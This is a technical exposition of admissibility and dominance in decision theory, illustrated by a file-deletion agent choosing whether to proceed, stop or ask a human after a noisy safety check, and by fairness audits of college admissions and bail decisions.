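A single rival dominates each of the three policies that use the check backwards, reacting more cautiously to a clear result than to a flag. Kempthorne gives a similar example, in which the owner of some oil rights inspects the rock and then drills, sells the rights, or sells part of them. Single rivals dominate four of the nine policies in that example, the three that treat promising rock as a bad sign and the one that always sells part of the rights.

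Like the estimator that always answers 7, an agent that runs every command regardless of the check passes the test, and so does one that refuses every command.

### Finding a dominating mixture

No single policy dominates (proceed, stop), but a mixture does. It follows (proceed, ask) with probability two thirds and (ask, ask) with probability one third, and its risks are

safe: 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 5 = 2

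harmful: 2/3 × 24 + 1/3 × 5 = 17.67.

The mixture's risk equals that of (proceed, stop) on safe commands and is 2.33 lower on harmful ones. The two policies in the mixture differ only when the check clears a command, so the mixture amounts to asking about every flagged command and one in three cleared commands. On safe commands, (proceed, stop) loses 2 by stopping the flagged ones, while the mixture loses 0.5 by asking about the flagged ones and 1.5 by asking about cleared ones. The mixture does better on harmful commands because asking about cleared commands catches a third of the harmful ones that the check missed.

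Comparing a policy with each rival separately cannot find such a mixture. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012), a paper on planning with incomplete information, describes pairwise comparisons as fast but unable to find every dominated option, and uses a linear programme to find the rest. A linear programme maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them, and standard software solves even large ones quickly.

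Let rᵢ be the risk in state i of the policy under test, Rᵢⱼ the risk of policy j in that state, and qⱼ the probability with which the mixture picks policy j. The programme chooses the q's to

maximise Σᵢ (rᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼRᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ qⱼRᵢⱼ ≤ rᵢ in every state i, with every qⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ qⱼ = 1.

The constraints require the mixture to be no worse than the policy under test in any state, and the objective is the mixture's total saving. If the largest saving is positive, the policy under test is inadmissible and the q's give a mixture that dominates it. If it is zero, the policy is admissible relative to the list. The list should include the policy under test, so that the constraints always have a solution. For (proceed, stop), the programme returns the mixture above, with a saving of 2.33. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give this programme in terms of players'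 utilities in a game. They also prove that if all the utilities are 0 or 1, any pure policy that a mixture dominates is also dominated by a pure policy. An evaluator whose policies each pass or fail every scenario with certainty therefore only needs to check for dominance by pure policies.

When a policy passes, the programme's *dual*, a second linear programme with the same optimal value, gives weights for a full-support prior of the kind the polytope theorem guarantees. For (ask, ask), one valid set of weights is 3 on safe and 1 on harmful, which corresponds to a prior under which one command in four is harmful.

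Planning software uses a slightly different pair of programmes to discard useless plans. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), one programme searches for a belief about the state under which the plan does better than every other plan, and its dual searches for the mixture of other plans that maximises the smallest improvement across states. Applied to (proceed, stop), the dual would choose (ask, ask) with probability 23% instead of 33%, for an improvement of about 0.45 in both states.

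This version is unsuitable for a strict application of Wald's test because it discards a plan that merely equals another in every state. A planner loses nothing by dropping a duplicate, but it would be unfair to fail an AI system for being as good as its rival. A theorem in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) shows that a pure policy is worse than some mixture in every state exactly when no prior makes it optimal. But the policy fails Wald's test if no full-support prior makes it optimal, even if some other prior does.

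### When there are too many policies to list

The unknowns in the linear programme can be the probabilities of taking each action after each observation, because a policy's risk in a state is linear in these probabilities. The risk is the sum, over observations and actions, of the probability of the observation in that state times the probability that the policy then takes the action times the loss. With three actions and ten observations, this gives 30 unknowns, instead of one for each of the 59,049 deterministic policies.

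Allowing mixtures makes dominance easier to test. Conitzer and Sandholm study games in which a player receives private information before acting. They prove that deciding whether some pure policy dominates a given one is NP-complete in these games, so no fast general method is known, while a single linear programme can decide whether a mixture does. Finding the dominating mixture that uses the fewest policies is NP-complete even in ordinary games, so the programme may return a mixture with more policies than necessary.

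Agents that act many times are harder to test. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) shows how to test whether a single action at one decision point in a two-player game is dominated by some randomisation over the other actions there. The obvious programme needs a constraint for each complete plan of the opponent, and the number of plans can grow exponentially. The paper uses duality to obtain an equivalent programme whose size is polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. This is a large improvement for games with manageable trees. But an agent that chooses among three actions twenty times in a row has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, so an evaluator would have to group similar situations first.

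### How much the verdict depends on the set-up

The verdict against (proceed, stop) is fragile. Each of these changes, made on its own, would make the policy admissible:

| Change | Risks of (proceed, stop) |
|---|---|
| The check flags 5% of safe commands instead of 10% | safe 1, harmful 20 |
| Clumsy and disguised harmful commands become separate states | safe 2, clumsy 5, disguised 50 |
| The human wrongly approves one harmful command in ten | safe 2, harmful 20 |
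| No human is available to ask | safe 2, harmful 20 |

The first change makes flags more reliable, so stopping flagged commands wastes less work. Under the second, the earlier mixture still does better on disguised commands, with a risk of 36.67 compared with 50. It does worse on clumsy commands, with a risk of 8.17 compared with 5, because the check catches nearly all of these and stopping them incurs no loss. Under the third, asking about a harmful command has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The fourth removes every rival that asks.

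The verdicts against the three backwards policies are much sturdier and hold under all four changes, as long as the policy is still available. An evaluator should therefore try a few such changes before failing a system, and report the dominating policy along with the verdict. The evaluator should also use a range of values for the loss from asking instead of a single number.

### Estimating the risks from test runs

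So far we have treated the error rates as known. In practice, an evaluator estimates the risks by running the system on test cases from each state and averaging the losses, so the estimates have sampling error. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), which proposes simulating an agent's behaviour before letting it act, recommends reporting confidence intervals for them. Its default method is the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the runs to see how much it varies.

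Suppose an evaluator compares (proceed, stop) with the dominating mixture on harmful commands. The true gap is 2.33, but each run of (proceed, stop) loses either 0 or 100. The losses have a standard deviation of 40 for (proceed, stop) and about 32 for the mixture. With n separate runs of each, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√((40² + 32²)/n) ≈ 51/√n.

With 200 runs per policy, the standard error is about 3.6, which is larger than the gap, and the mixture would look worse than (proceed, stop) in about one test out of four. The gap reaches twice its standard error at about 1,900 runs per policy. With 20,000 runs per policy, the standard error falls to 0.36 and the gap is clear.

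The test needs far fewer runs if both policies face the same commands with the same results from the check. Much of the random variation then cancels out, and about 450 commands are enough. If the evaluator also replaces the mixture's coin toss with its known average, about 160 are enough. This second step requires knowing the probability that the policy picks each action after each observation. For a learned agent, the evaluator may also have to estimate those probabilities.

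On safe commands, both policies have a risk of exactly 2, so the estimate for the mixture will come out higher about half the time, however many runs the evaluator makes. The evaluator can state in advance what difference is too small to matter, or pick a mixture that has a lower risk in every state, such as the one that lowers it by 0.45 in both. But a smaller gap is harder to detect, and with separate runs this one would take about 55,000 harmful commands per policy to reach twice its standard error.

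Noise can also make one policy appear to dominate another when it doesn't. If two policies are identical and there are two states, one of them will look better in both states in half of all tests. With many states, noise becomes more likely to hide real dominance. If a rival is truly better in each of 20 states by one standard error, it will look better in all 20 only about 3% of the time.

The linear programme makes false alarms more likely, because it searches all mixtures for the one with the best estimated risks and so tends to pick policies that did well in testing by chance. An evaluator can guard against this by using half of the runs to find the mixture and the other half to estimate its advantage.

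Adding runs until the result looks significant raises the false-alarm rate of a standard test. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated this by tossing a fair coin and testing whether it was fair, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Checking the data after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses raised the actual rate to 16.5%. A test designed for continuous monitoring kept it at 3.1%.

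### A forecaster that looks coherent

The main example in Polson and Zantedeschi's paper is a forecaster that has good statistical properties but is inadmissible. It predicts the chance of an event from its observed frequency, so after 3 accidents in 10 trials, it predicts a 3/10 chance of an accident.

This forecaster's predictions are consistent with each other. If its forecast of a 0.3 chance of an accident is correct, its next forecast will be 4/11 with probability 0.3 and 3/11 with probability 0.7. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3, so the expected change in the forecast is zero. As the trials accumulate, the forecast approaches the true rate.

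The loss is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. After ten trials without an accident, the observed frequency gives a forecast of 0, so the loss is infinite if an accident follows. This sequence has positive probability whenever the true rate is strictly between 0 and 1, so the forecaster's risk is infinite in every such state. A rival that adds half an accident and half a non-accident to the record predicts (3 + ½)/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.32 after three accidents in ten trials and 0.5/11 ≈ 0.05 after none. Its risk is always finite because its forecast is never 0 or 1, so it dominates the observed frequency across these states.

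Here too, admissibility depends on the list of states. Polson and Zantedeschi exclude true rates of exactly 0 and 1. If we add them, the observed frequency becomes admissible. Its loss is zero when accidents are impossible. Any rule that matches this must also predict 0 after a record without accidents, so it too has infinite risk at every rate between 0 and 1.

Test runs can miss this failure. Polson and Zantedeschi ran 10,000 simulations with a true rate of 0.3, replacing forecasts of 0 and 1 with values one millionth away to keep the losses finite. After 5 trials, the average loss was 1.286 for the observed frequency and 0.694 for its rival. After 50 trials, both averages were 0.621. The unmodified forecaster's risk is still infinite after 50 trials, but the chance that all 50 outcomes are the same is about 2 in 100 million, so 10,000 simulations will almost certainly not include such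 a record. An evaluator can find the problem by reading the formula or by testing the forecaster on a record with no accidents. This argument against the observed frequency fails under a bounded loss, such as squared error, because a mistaken forecast of 0 then has a finite loss.

### Guarantees that do not carry over

An AI product may combine a model that makes predictions, a monitor that raises alarms, a wrapper that attaches a margin of error, and a strategy that learns as it goes. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a separate standard for each. The predictor must be admissible in Wald's sense. The monitor must keep its false-alarm rate within a limit no matter when someone stops watching, without wasting evidence. The margins of error must contain the true value at the stated rate and be no wider than necessary. The strategy's average loss must approach the best possible.

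For every ordered pair of these standards, Polson and Zantedeschi construct a system that meets the first and fails the second. One such system combines a valid monitor with a predictor that always predicts 0. They acknowledge that this result may look true by definition, since the standards apply to different components, and most of their examples simply pair a good component with a bad one. One exception is a forecaster that always predicts 0.3, which is admissible for the same reason as the estimator that always answers 7. If the true rate is 0.7, its average log loss is 0.95, compared with 0.61 for someone who knows the rate, and the gap remains because the forecast never changes.

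A certificate for the file-deletion agent's check therefore does not cover the agent itself. A vendor could prove that the check flags 80% of harmful commands and 10% of safe ones, and the agent could still follow the rule (stop, proceed).

### Another meaning of "admissible"

Some recent work on AI uses "admissible" for a policy that stays within limits on risk. In Duffey's framework, a policy can count as admissible if its estimated probability of breaking a rule is below one threshold and its average loss in the worst few per cent of simulated runs is below another. The framework then compares expected utility among the policies that qualify. Unlike Wald's test, this test of admissibility requires a probability distribution over scenarios and measures each policy against thresholds instead of against other policies.

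A policy can be admissible in one of these senses and not the other. Suppose one command in ten is harmful, and the only limit is that the agent may run harmful commands at most 5% of the time. The policy (proceed, proceed) runs them 10% of the time and breaks the limit, although it is admissible in Wald's sense. The policy (proceed, stop) runs them 2% of the time and stays within the limit, although a mixture dominates it. The policy (stop, ask) never runs a harmful command, so it meets any limit of this kind, but (ask, stop) never runs one either and has lower risk in both states.

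## What can be ruled out when the utility function is left open

The verdicts on the file-deletion agent used exact losses, such as 5 for asking a human and 100 for running a harmful command. An evaluator may know only how the actions rank in each state, for example that asking about a safe command is worse than running it but better than stopping it. Or they may know only a range for a loss, such as between 2 and 5 for asking. Dominance can exclude some policies in both cases.

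### Which features of the losses matter

As in the commuter example, doubling all the losses in one state or adding a constant to them leaves the same policies dominated, although rescaling changes the prior that a surviving policy implies. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, prove a converse for finite problems with at least two states. If a formula changes the payoffs of every option in the same way and never alters which options survive dominance by mixtures in any problem, then it only rescales and shifts the payoffs of each state separately.

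We can use this freedom to scale the losses in each state from 0 for the best action to 1 for the worst. On safe commands, proceeding has a loss of 0, stopping has a loss of 1, and asking has a loss of a = 5/20 = 0.25. On harmful commands, stopping has a loss of 0, proceeding has a loss of 1, and asking has a loss of b = 5/100 = 0.05. Dominance depends only on a and b. An evaluator who knows only how the actions rank in each state knows only that a and b are between 0 and 1.

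The exact values of a and b matter because the check is noisy. With a perfect check, every pure policy would lead to a single action in each state, so the order of the losses would be enough to compare any two policies. With the noisy check, (proceed, stop) has a risk of 20 on harmful commands, while the risk of (ask, ask) equals the loss from asking. Asking ranks between stopping and proceeding whether that loss is 5 or 25, but (ask, ask) has a lower risk than (proceed, stop) at 5 and a higher risk at 25.

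Mixtures have a similar effect even if the agent observes nothing. An agent that stops with probability q and otherwise proceeds has rescaled risks of q on safe commands and 1 − q on harmful ones, which add up to 1. So if a + b is above 1, some such mixture dominates asking. For example, if asking has a loss of 18, the sum is 18/20 + 18/100 = 1.08. If the evaluator strongly dislikes large losses and squares them all, their order stays the same but the sum becomes 324/400 + 324/10,000 ≈ 0.84, so asking survives. Curello and colleagues show that, in general, making the evaluator more risk-averse in each state never removes a survivor and may add some.

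### What the order alone excludes

The order is enough to exclude (ask, proceed), (stop, proceed) and (stop, ask), the three policies that react to the flag in the wrong direction. In each case, swapping the two actions gives a better policy. For example, (stop, proceed) stops 90% of safe commands and 20% of harmful ones, while (proceed, stop) stops 10% of safe commands and 80% of harmful ones. Both policies proceed with the rest, so the swapped policy has lower risk in both states whatever the sizes of the losses.

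The order can't exclude any of the other six. Five of them are admissible when asking has a loss of 5, and the sixth, (proceed, stop), is admissible when asking has a loss of 15.

### Where the verdict switches

Let c be the loss from asking, the same in both states, and keep the other losses at 20 and 100. We can change (proceed, stop) in two ways to make use of the human:

| Change | Effect on safe risk | Effect on harmful risk |
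|---|---|---|
| Ask about flagged commands instead of stopping them | falls by 0.1(20 − c) | rises by 0.8c |
| Ask about cleared commands instead of running them | rises by 0.9c | falls by 0.2(100 − c) |

Neither change alone lowers both risks. Suppose we make the first change for all flagged commands and the second for a fraction t of cleared ones. Both risks fall if

0.9ct < 0.1(20 − c) and 0.2(100 − c)t > 0.8c.

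A suitable t exists exactly when

0.1(20 − c) × 0.2(100 − c) > 0.8c × 0.9c,

which simplifies to 35c² + 120c − 2000 < 0, or c below about 6.04. At c = 5, the two sides of the product inequality are 28.5 and 18, so (proceed, stop) is inadmissible. At c = 15 they are 8.5 and 162, and (proceed, stop) is admissible, because changes that don't involve asking fail to produce a dominating rival either.

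Above 6.04, (ask, ask) is inadmissible instead. Undoing the two changes means stopping flagged commands and running cleared ones rather than asking about them, so the inequality for (ask, ask) is the same one with the sign reversed. At c = 15, (ask, ask) has a risk of 15 in both states. A policy that stops every flagged command, asks about half of the cleared ones and runs the other half has lower risks, 8.75 and 11.5. Above about 16.67, a + b exceeds 1, and every policy that ever asks is inadmissible.

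In terms of a and b, (proceed, stop) is inadmissible when

a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b) < 1/36.

The 36 is the product of two ratios that describe the check. A flag is 8 times as likely on a harmful command as on a safe one, and a clear result is 4.5 times as likely on a safe command as on a harmful one, so the product is 8 × 4.5 = 36. For the better check in the previous section, which flags 90% of harmful commands and 5% of safe ones, the product is 171 and the switch point drops to about 3.1. The more accurate the check is, the smaller the loss from asking the human has to be for asking to displace (proceed, stop).

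The following table shows what an evaluator can exclude besides the three backwards policies:

| Knowledge about the loss from asking | Also excluded |
|---|---|
| Order only | None |
| Between 2 and 10 | None |
| Between 2 and 5 | (proceed, stop) |
| Between 10 and 15 | (ask, ask) |
| Exactly 5 | (proceed, stop) |
| Exactly 15 | (ask, ask) |

In this example, a range for c that lies entirely on one side of 6.04 is as useful as an exact value. Asking about every flagged command and one in four cleared ones gives risks of 0.325c and 15 + 0.85c. For c between 2 and 5, these are at most 1.625 and 19.25, both lower than the 2 and 20 of (proceed, stop), so the evaluator can fail (proceed, stop) without an exact value for c. If the range is 2 to 10, either (proceed, stop) or (ask, ask) is inadmissible at every value except 6.04, but the evaluator can't tell which and has to pass both.

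### One better rival, or a different one each time

A *utility class* is the set of utility functions that the people judging a policy are willing to consider. One policy dominates another over the class if its risk is no higher in any state under any of these functions, and lower in at least one state under at least one of them. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use a similar definition to audit college admissions in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They call the dominance strong if the dominating policy is strictly better under every utility function in the class.

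It is easy to confuse "one rival is better for every utility function" with "for every utility function, some rival is better". The second claim is weaker, because the rival can change with the utility function. The same gap arises when the probabilities are uncertain instead of the utilities. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Three of the available bets have these payoffs:

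| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2.35 | 2.35 |

C is never the best bet, because B has a higher expected payoff than C if the chance of heads is above 35%, and A does if it is below about 41%. But neither A nor B is better than C for every chance of heads.

Two rules for keeping options give different results for C. *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley championed, keeps an option unless one rival is better under every probability in the set, so it keeps C. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces this rule to work by the economist Robert Aumann in 1962. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set, so it drops C. Both rules apply in the same way to a set of utility functions. An option that is best under some utility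 function can't have a rival that is better under all of them, so maximality keeps everything that E-admissibility keeps.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options. If the set of probabilities is convex, they also agree when mixtures are available. Choosing A with probability 1/5 and B otherwise yields 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, so this mixture beats C and both rules drop C. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility, which never keeps an option that a mixture beats. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives separate axioms for each rule, so people can also argue about which axioms they accept. For an audit without mixtures, maximality has the practical advantage that every rejection comes with a specific policy the developer could have used instead.

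Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, proves a similar result for classes of utility functions. Several people face a lottery over finitely many outcomes, and we know only that each person's utility function belongs to some class. One lottery dominates another if it is sure to be at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. Suppose the classes are convex and *relatively open* (roughly, they leave out their own boundaries). Then, if no lottery dominates a given lottery, we can choose a utility function from each person's class and a positive weight for each person so that the given lottery maximises the weighted sum of expected utilities.

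Replacing people with states and outcomes with pure policies turns this result into a complete class theorem for unknown losses. A policy that is not ruled out over the whole class is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior and some loss from the class. This requires the loss in each state to be able to vary independently of the losses in the other states.

Carroll gives counterexamples showing that his result can fail if any one of his conditions is dropped. The class of possible utility functions is not convex, for instance, if an agent can name files by date or by project and we know that the user prefers one of these but not which. No alternative to choosing by a fair coin toss is better for both kinds of user, yet every user would prefer their favourite to the coin toss. Adding users who are indifferent between the two schemes would make the class convex, and the coin toss would be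 as good as any other choice for them.

Openness matters because of borderline cases. Suppose we know that option A is either worse than B, or exactly as good as B and worse than C. Always choosing A is never best. But a policy that sometimes picks C may do worse in the first case, because C could be terrible, and a policy that uses only A and B would be no better in the second. So no policy is sure to be better than always choosing A.

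The number of outcomes also has to be finite. Suppose someone can choose any amount x from 0 to 1, and their utility is px − qx², where p and q are unknown positive numbers. Choosing 0 is undominated because any positive amount is worse than 0 if q is large enough. But for any particular p and q, a small enough positive amount is better than 0. The forecaster who always predicts 0 passed Wald's test for much the same reason.

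### More is better, and aversion to risk

Some utility classes are broad enough that people with very different goals can accept them. One contains every utility function that increases with the amount of something good, such as money. A gamble has at least as much expected utility as another under all of these functions if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to reach that threshold. If it is also strictly more likely to reach some threshold, it *first-order stochastically dominates* the other. Carroll points out that this is the same as dominance when we know only the order of the outcomes. We used this kind of dominance above to exclude the three backwards policies, and Manski and Tetenov's stricter version of Wald's test applies it in each state.

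*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes stochastic dominance as much less controversial than the standard axioms of expected utility, because the best-known alternatives to expected utility also respect it. The paper proposes that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no other option stochastically dominates it. If the probabilities of the states are known, this rules out more options than comparing payoffs state by state. Suppose one option pays 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and another pays 0 on heads and 2 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first stochastically dominates it because it always pays at least 1 and has the same chance of paying 2. This argument doesn't work for Wald's test, which assumes no probabilities for the states.

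A narrower class contains only the increasing functions that are also concave. A person with such a utility function never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain. One gamble *second-order stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as good under all of these functions and better under some. To check this for losses, we compare the expected amount by which each gamble's loss exceeds k, for every level k. The dominating gamble's expected excess is never larger.

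This test separates the two verdicts in the file-deletion example. When asking has a loss of 5, the mixture from the previous section asks about every flagged command and one in three cleared ones. On safe commands, it loses 5 about 40% of the time, while (proceed, stop) loses 20 about 10% of the time. The average losses are equal, but the mixture's are less spread out. On harmful commands, the mixture loses 100 about 13% of the time and 5 otherwise, while (proceed, stop) loses 100 about 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. The mixture has a lower average loss and loses 100 less often, so the verdict against (proceed, stop) holds for any degree of risk aversion.

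The verdict against (ask, ask) at a loss of 15 does not hold when the utility function is left open. That policy always loses exactly 15, while any other policy sometimes loses 20 on a safe command or 100 on a harmful one. A sufficiently risk-averse evaluator would choose (ask, ask), so no other policy dominates it over the whole class of utility functions.

*Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) treats ordinary dominance in games, Blackwell's comparison of information sources, and both kinds of stochastic dominance as cases of one general relation. Cheng and Börgers show that, under certain assumptions, every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

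### Agents that act many times

Researchers usually model an agent that acts repeatedly as facing a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some situation and takes an action, which earns a reward and sets the odds for the next situation. (The literature calls the situations "states", but they are not states in Wald's sense, because the agent knows which one it is in.)

Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is then

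Σ f(s, a) r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the reward. The value is linear in the rewards, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls "an amazing property". It means that we can search for rewards that favour a given policy with a linear programme, much as we searched for priors.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) suppose that the rewards are known only to satisfy some linear inequalities, such as an upper and a lower limit for each. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function that satisfies the inequalities, which is the definition of E-admissibility. Maximality keeps the same policies if it rejects a policy only when some rival is strictly better for every reward function, because the set of reward functions is convex and the agent can randomise.

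The πWitness algorithm builds a list of the policies that cannot be ruled out. It starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary permitted reward function. For each policy on the list, it considers taking a different action at the first step and following the policy from then on. It uses a linear programme to search for permitted rewards under which this deviation is better than every policy on the list. If there are any, it computes the best policy for those rewards and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no deviation leads to a new policy.

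The number of survivors depends heavily on how many numbers describe the reward. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 64 situations and found these averages:

| Numbers describing the reward | Survivors | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Adding situations had much less effect. When the reward depended on two features, increasing the number of situations from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11.

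Very many policies can still survive. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) give an upper limit on the number of survivors, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. For 5 actions and 64 situations, that limit is about 5 × 10⁴⁴. In their random problems of that size, with four numbers describing the reward, an average of about 10,700 policies survived, compared with Regan and Boutilier's 10. The size of a problem is therefore a poor predictor of how many policies dominance will exclude.

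Oh and Kim speed up the search by using the fact that each survivor is optimal in its own region of reward functions. Their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of survivors. They find the boundaries of a region from a set of linear inequalities, which hold when no single change of action would improve the policy. An evaluator who wants to test just one pure policy can solve one linear programme to check whether any permitted reward function satisfies all of that policy's inequalities, without listing the survivors.

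People who want to choose a policy, rather than just test one, often need only a small part of the list of surviving policies. Regan and Boutilier use the survivors to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In problems with 256 situations, the first 500 survivors were enough to bring the error in that regret below 2%. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they also shorten the list by asking the user questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least some number. Each answer rules out some of the permitted reward functions, and the algorithm drops the policies that were optimal only for those.

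Later work mostly avoids listing the policies. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the number of separate rewards before learning policies that do well under different weightings of the rewards. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one network that takes the weights as an input, so one set of parameters can represent many policies.

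*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) bounds how much data an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy for every weighted average of m known reward functions. The agent uses the data to learn what its actions lead to, and it can reuse that knowledge for every reward function. The amount of data needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of m, even though the number of policies that can't be ruled out can grow much faster.

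## Two audits that used dominance: college admissions and bail

Researchers have used dominance over a utility class to evaluate decisions about people. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied algorithms that admit students to college under a fairness rule, and other researchers studied judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail.

### Admissions under a fairness rule

In the admissions example, a college sees each applicant's test score and race and sets a probability of admitting them. It can admit only a fixed share of applicants, called the budget. The utility of admitting an applicant is

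u = (chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0).

The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education. With λ = 1/4, a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as another applicant with a 75% chance. The utility class contains one utility function for each λ ≥ 0. We assume the makeup of the applicant pool is known, so each policy has one expected utility for each λ. Dominance here is a comparison of policies across values of λ instead of across Wald's states.

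All these utility functions rank applicants within a group by their chance of graduating. Suppose a policy admits someone with a 40% chance and rejects someone from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping them raises utility by 0.3 whatever λ is. An undominated policy must therefore have a cut-off for each group, admitting everyone above it and nobody below it. The cut-offs can differ between groups, and a larger λ favours a lower cut-off for the target group.

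Nilforoshan and colleagues considered five definitions of fairness. They are causal definitions, because they refer to what would have happened if the college's decision or the applicant's race had been different:

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, each group has the same admission rate, and likewise among those who would not |
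| Conditional principal fairness | Each group has the same admission rate among applicants who share certain characteristics and would have the same results if admitted and if rejected |
| Counterfactual fairness | Applicants with a given race and score would have the same admission rate if their race, and everything it affects, had been different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for certain routes by which race affects the decision, such as through schooling and then test scores |

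They proved that, for almost every possible applicant pool, any policy that meets one of the last four definitions is strongly dominated, meaning that another policy within the budget is better for every λ.

We can see why by counting requirements. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. Under equalised odds, admission rates must match among applicants who would graduate, and an undominated policy must also fill all the places. These two requirements determine both cut-offs. Equalised odds also requires admission rates to match among applicants who would not graduate, but they now match only by coincidence, which a slight change in the applicant pool would end. A policy that satisfies equalised odds therefore almost always departs from the cut-offs or leaves places empty, and the college can improve on it for every λ.

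The theorem assumes that predicted chances of graduating vary continuously, so there can be exceptions when many applicants have exactly the same predicted chance. It also concerns exact fairness, so it does not cover a college that tolerates a small difference in admission rates. And a policy can be strongly dominated even if the possible improvement is tiny.

Counterfactual predictive parity is less strict, and an undominated policy can sometimes meet it. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that no undominated policy can meet it in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

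### When the only fair policy is a lottery

Path-specific fairness can require the college to ignore test scores. Suppose race affects scores through schooling, and the college must remove this effect. Each applicant's probability of admission must then equal the probability averaged over the scores they might have had in the other group.

Suppose the highest probability of admission is 90%. For applicants with that probability, the average probability over the scores they might have had must also be 90%. No score has a probability above 90%, so each of those scores must have exactly 90%. If these applicants might have had any score, everyone in the other group has a 90% probability. The probability for each remaining applicant is an average of these, so it is 90% too. The college must therefore admit everyone with the same probability, which the budget determines.

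This result depends on how race affects scores. If race shifted every score by exactly five points, the college could use cut-offs that differ by five points. If race had no effect on age and the college also knew applicants' ages, it could favour older applicants, but it still could not favour those with higher scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and enough places to admit half. Target-group applicants had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and their scores. Under the simulation's equations, an admitted applicant with average preparation for their group has a 50% chance of graduating if they are in the target group and a 73% chance if they are not. With λ = 1/4, the researchers found the best policy under each of the five definitions. For each of these policies, an alternative produced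 more graduates and admitted more people from the target group.

Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the best policy was to admit each applicant with probability 1/2. This lottery admits about 16,700 people from the target group, and the simulation's equations imply that about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the highest-scoring half of each group, it would admit the same number from the target group and about 38,000 of the admitted students would graduate, which is better for every λ.

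### People outside the utility class

Some people value a fairness rule for its own sake. They may think unequal schooling should not affect admission, regardless of how many students graduate. Their utility depends on how the college decides as well as on whom it admits, so no value of λ represents it. The theorem therefore does not show that they are mistaken to prefer the lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that we should choose policies for their expected consequences. They would put a preference for diversity into the utility function instead of restricting which policies are allowed, though they acknowledge that people's preferences are hard to elicit and the effects of decisions are hard to estimate. They also warn that fairness rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect. This is a good reply to people who support a fairness rule because they expect it to increase diversity,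 but it does not refute those who would keep the rule even if it meant fewer graduates and less diversity.

The utility class also leaves out some people who care only about consequences. Rejected applicants can graduate from another college, so someone who wants more graduates overall should look at how much admission raises each applicant's chance of graduating. In the simulation, admission raises that chance from 38% to 50% for a target-group applicant with average preparation, but only from 92% to 95% for a very well-prepared one. Someone who cares about this increase would rank applicants within a group differently from someone who counts graduates among the admitted. The theorem can cover a class of either kind of person, but not a class that includes both.

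Here too, whether a policy is dominated depends on which policies are available. Admitting the top half of each group requires different cut-offs for different races. If the law forbids such cut-offs, this policy is unavailable and cannot dominate the lottery.

### Judges and an algorithm

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law tells judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared judges with an algorithm on 554,689 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained the algorithm on 80% of the cases to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and tested it on the other 20%.

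Judges released 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants that the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

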